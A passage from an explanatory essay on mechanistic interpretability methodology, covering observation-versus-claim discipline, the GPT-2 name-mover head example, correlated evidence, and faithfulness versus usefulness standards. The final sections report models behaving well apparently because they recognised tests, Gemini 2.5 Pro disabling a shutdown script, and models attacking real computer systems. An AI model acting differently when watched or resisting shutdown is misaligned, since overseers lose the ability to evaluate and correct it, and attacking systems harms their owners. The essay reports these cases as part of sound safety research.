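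Across 100 trained networks, the program based on Stander and colleagues' account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did depart from the new account. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the program may have underestimated the network's accuracy.

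Stander and colleagues had supported their account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account can't be true, and the results still supported it. The interventions therefore could not distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one.

Lan and colleagues describe the first two papers as partly correct but incomparable because of inconsistent methods. The analysis by Wu and colleagues suggests instead that the two observations are compatible and only the interpretations conflicted. Together, the observations are equivalent to the new account's description of one input of a single neuron, though they leave open how the neurons work together. If both papers had listed their measurements separately from the algorithm they inferred, readers could have accepted both sets of measurements and kept the question of the algorithm open.

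Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which researchers would draw guidelines. They also propose software that links each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption were refuted, the software would flag every claim that depends on it. A precedent from biology is MIAME, a standard that specifies the minimum information a report on a microarray experiment must contain. The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

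Their own example supports the warning. One of their draft guidelines is to use causal interventions, which Stander and colleagues had done. Another is to run the method on a case where it should fail, which would have exposed the problem.

### From an observation to a claim

A researcher can keep the two apart by writing a result up in this order:

1. Write down the observation, with the model, prompts, settings and unscaled numbers. Use only words for things that someone measured.
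2. Write down the claim, and decide whether it is an association, an effect, a mechanism or a general claim.
3. List the assumptions that lead from the observation to the claim.
4. Name a rival explanation that predicts the same observation.
5. Find a test on which the claim and the rival predict different results, write down both predictions, and run it.
6. State the scope: which models, prompts, positions and interventions the evidence covers.

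The fifth step takes the most work. For claims about the mechanistic role of a sparse autoencoder feature, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a change in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways, which are usually the basis of a rival explanation.

### Rewriting a claim about head 9.9

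An abstract might contain the sentence "Head 9.9 is a name mover that sends the indirect object to the output, which is how GPT-2 small solves the task."

The evidence for this claim comes from the head's attention weights, from patching its output in both directions, and from the copying test, which showed that the head tends to write the name it attends to.

The claim is about a mechanism, so it depends on the patching assumptions. Pathway exclusivity is plausible because the head also attends to the right name in clean runs, so patching isn't restoring the output through a normally inactive route. Completeness fails because replacing the outputs of all three name movers with averages hardly changes the logit difference. The words "which is how GPT-2 small solves the task" must therefore be removed.

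Another possible explanation is that the earlier heads that direct head 9.9 identify who is acting, not which name is repeated, and head 9.9 then copies the other person's name. In the standard prompt, John is both the repeated name and the one who gives the drink, so both explanations predict the same attention pattern.

Adding "Mary had a good day" to the prompt distinguishes between the two interpretations. If head 9.9 responds to repeated names, it should now attend less to Mary, whose name also occurs twice. If it responds only to who gives the drink, its attention should stay the same, because John is still the giver. GPT-2 small makes far more errors on such prompts, which favours the repetition interpretation, but the error rate measures the whole model. Testing the claim about head 9.9 requires recording its attention weights on the same prompts.

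The original sentence then becomes three statements:

- Observation: "On IOI prompts, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small gave an average attention weight of 0.81 from the final word to the indirect object. On 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt used unrelated names, restoring its output raised the logit difference by an average of 2.58, and corrupting it lowered the difference by 0.29."
- Supported inference: "On these prompts, head 9.9 copies a name from the position it attends to, and earlier heads influence which name that is."
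- Untested hypothesis: "Head 9.9 also copies unrepeated names in ordinary prose."

The copying test supports the inference, as does the experiment in which signals from swapped sentences made the name movers copy "John". The inference may well be true, but all of these experiments used sentences built from templates. An abstract can state both the inference and its scope. The paper can still call the head a "name mover", as long as it states which tests support the label.

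### When agreement between methods adds support

Researchers often strengthen a claim by showing that two methods agree. This agreement is weaker evidence if both methods would be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each of two tests comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability of the claim to 80%. Two raise it to 94% if the tests err independently:

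0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

Now suppose three quarters of the false positives come from a shared assumption that makes both tests positive when it fails. When the claim is false, both tests are then positive 15.3% of the time instead of 4%. Two positive results raise the probability that the claim is true to only 81%, so the second test adds almost nothing.

Many pairs of methods share an assumption in this way. Zero ablation and mean ablation both remove a head from a working network, so both can underestimate the head's importance if a backup head compensates for the loss. A label may score well on both detection and fuzzing because both tests use the same narrow sample of text. An interpretability agent that proposes a hypothesis, picks the prompts and judges the result uses the same memory of published papers in all three steps.

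In other cases, analysts use one method to choose what to test with the other. If an analyst picks ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by their attention weights and patches only those, a large patching effect is still good evidence about the patched head. It isn't evidence that attention weights identify the important heads, because the other 134 might have effects just as large. Patching a random sample of them would test this. The analyst should also patch on new prompts, since a head that stood out by luck on the original prompts may stand out on them again when patched.

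Methods must also agree at the level of the claim, so agreement on average isn't enough to support a claim about individual facts. Causal tracing and model editing both pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL on average, but in GPT-J, tracing a single fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

Claude's unexpected switches into Russian are a case of more useful agreement. A verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian early in the conversation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. These examples are independent evidence, because an error in the verbaliser could not have put them in the training data. Steering the model with an edited description gives less independent evidence, because the steering vector comes from the same reconstructor that helped to train the verbaliser.

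### Faithful explanation as the standard

All of this assumes that there is a true account of the mechanism for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises has learned some structure from its data, and that its internal steps are already an implicit explanation of its output, which researchers can describe correctly or incorrectly.

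They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that

s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i

where x_i is the model's activation and s_i is the activation that the explanation predicts. Two algorithms that always give the same answer by different steps are equally faithful in the first sense but can differ in the second. This is stricter than circuit faithfulness, which compares only outputs.

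The definition leaves several choices to the researcher. An exact copy of the network satisfies it perfectly but explains nothing, so an explanation must also be shorter than what it explains, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise. An explanation such as "find the repeated name and output the other one" predicts no activations until someone decides which activation stands for "the repeated name". If that mapping is flexible enough, almost any algorithm will fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the required precision depends on the purpose. Explanatory faithfulness is well defined once a researcher has fixed the inputs, the mapping and the tolerance, and a paper that uses the term should report all three.

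Whether people can attain such explanations is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the conjecture, and a network might rely on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms.

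In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of an early image model rose from almost none to 99% to 100% with improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data. Finding a neuron easy to interpret is a judgement of plausibility, so each interpretation still needs a test.

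The accuracy guarantees for the permutation networks, which Jaburi also worked on, come closer to meeting the standard. An explanation rates better under them if it is both accurate and short. But they succeeded on about half of the networks, and all of the networks had one hidden layer and performed a task that mathematicians fully understand.

### Usefulness as the standard

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), they recommend judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, but learned little from the accuracy scores about what the method was good for.

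The researchers learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda says that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that simpler methods do better at detecting or changing a known concept.

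The team's main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

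Subtracting the vector showed that the original score was unreliable, provided that subtracting other vectors of the same size has no such effect. It doesn't show that the vector represents a belief about being tested, since it could represent the style of test prompts. It also doesn't show that 8% is the rate in real use, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have disturbed something else.

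A second example used no evidence from inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. That fits confusion, but a model that preferred to keep running and obeyed only unambiguous orders would also have complied.

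The main risk, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers optimise the proxy and lose sight of the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

Unlike the truth of an explanation, usefulness also varies with the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes information about language from text representations to improve multilingual search, and another that strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language. Both can succeed without anyone knowing how the original model uses that information. They conclude that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails.

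The two standards overlap, because Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the aim is to understand something, and researchers would also test such predictions to check a mechanistic explanation. Some practical work still needs the stricter standard. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's investigations of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. A steering vector that prevents the next attack would be useful, but it wouldn't show what the model was "thinking" during the earlier one.
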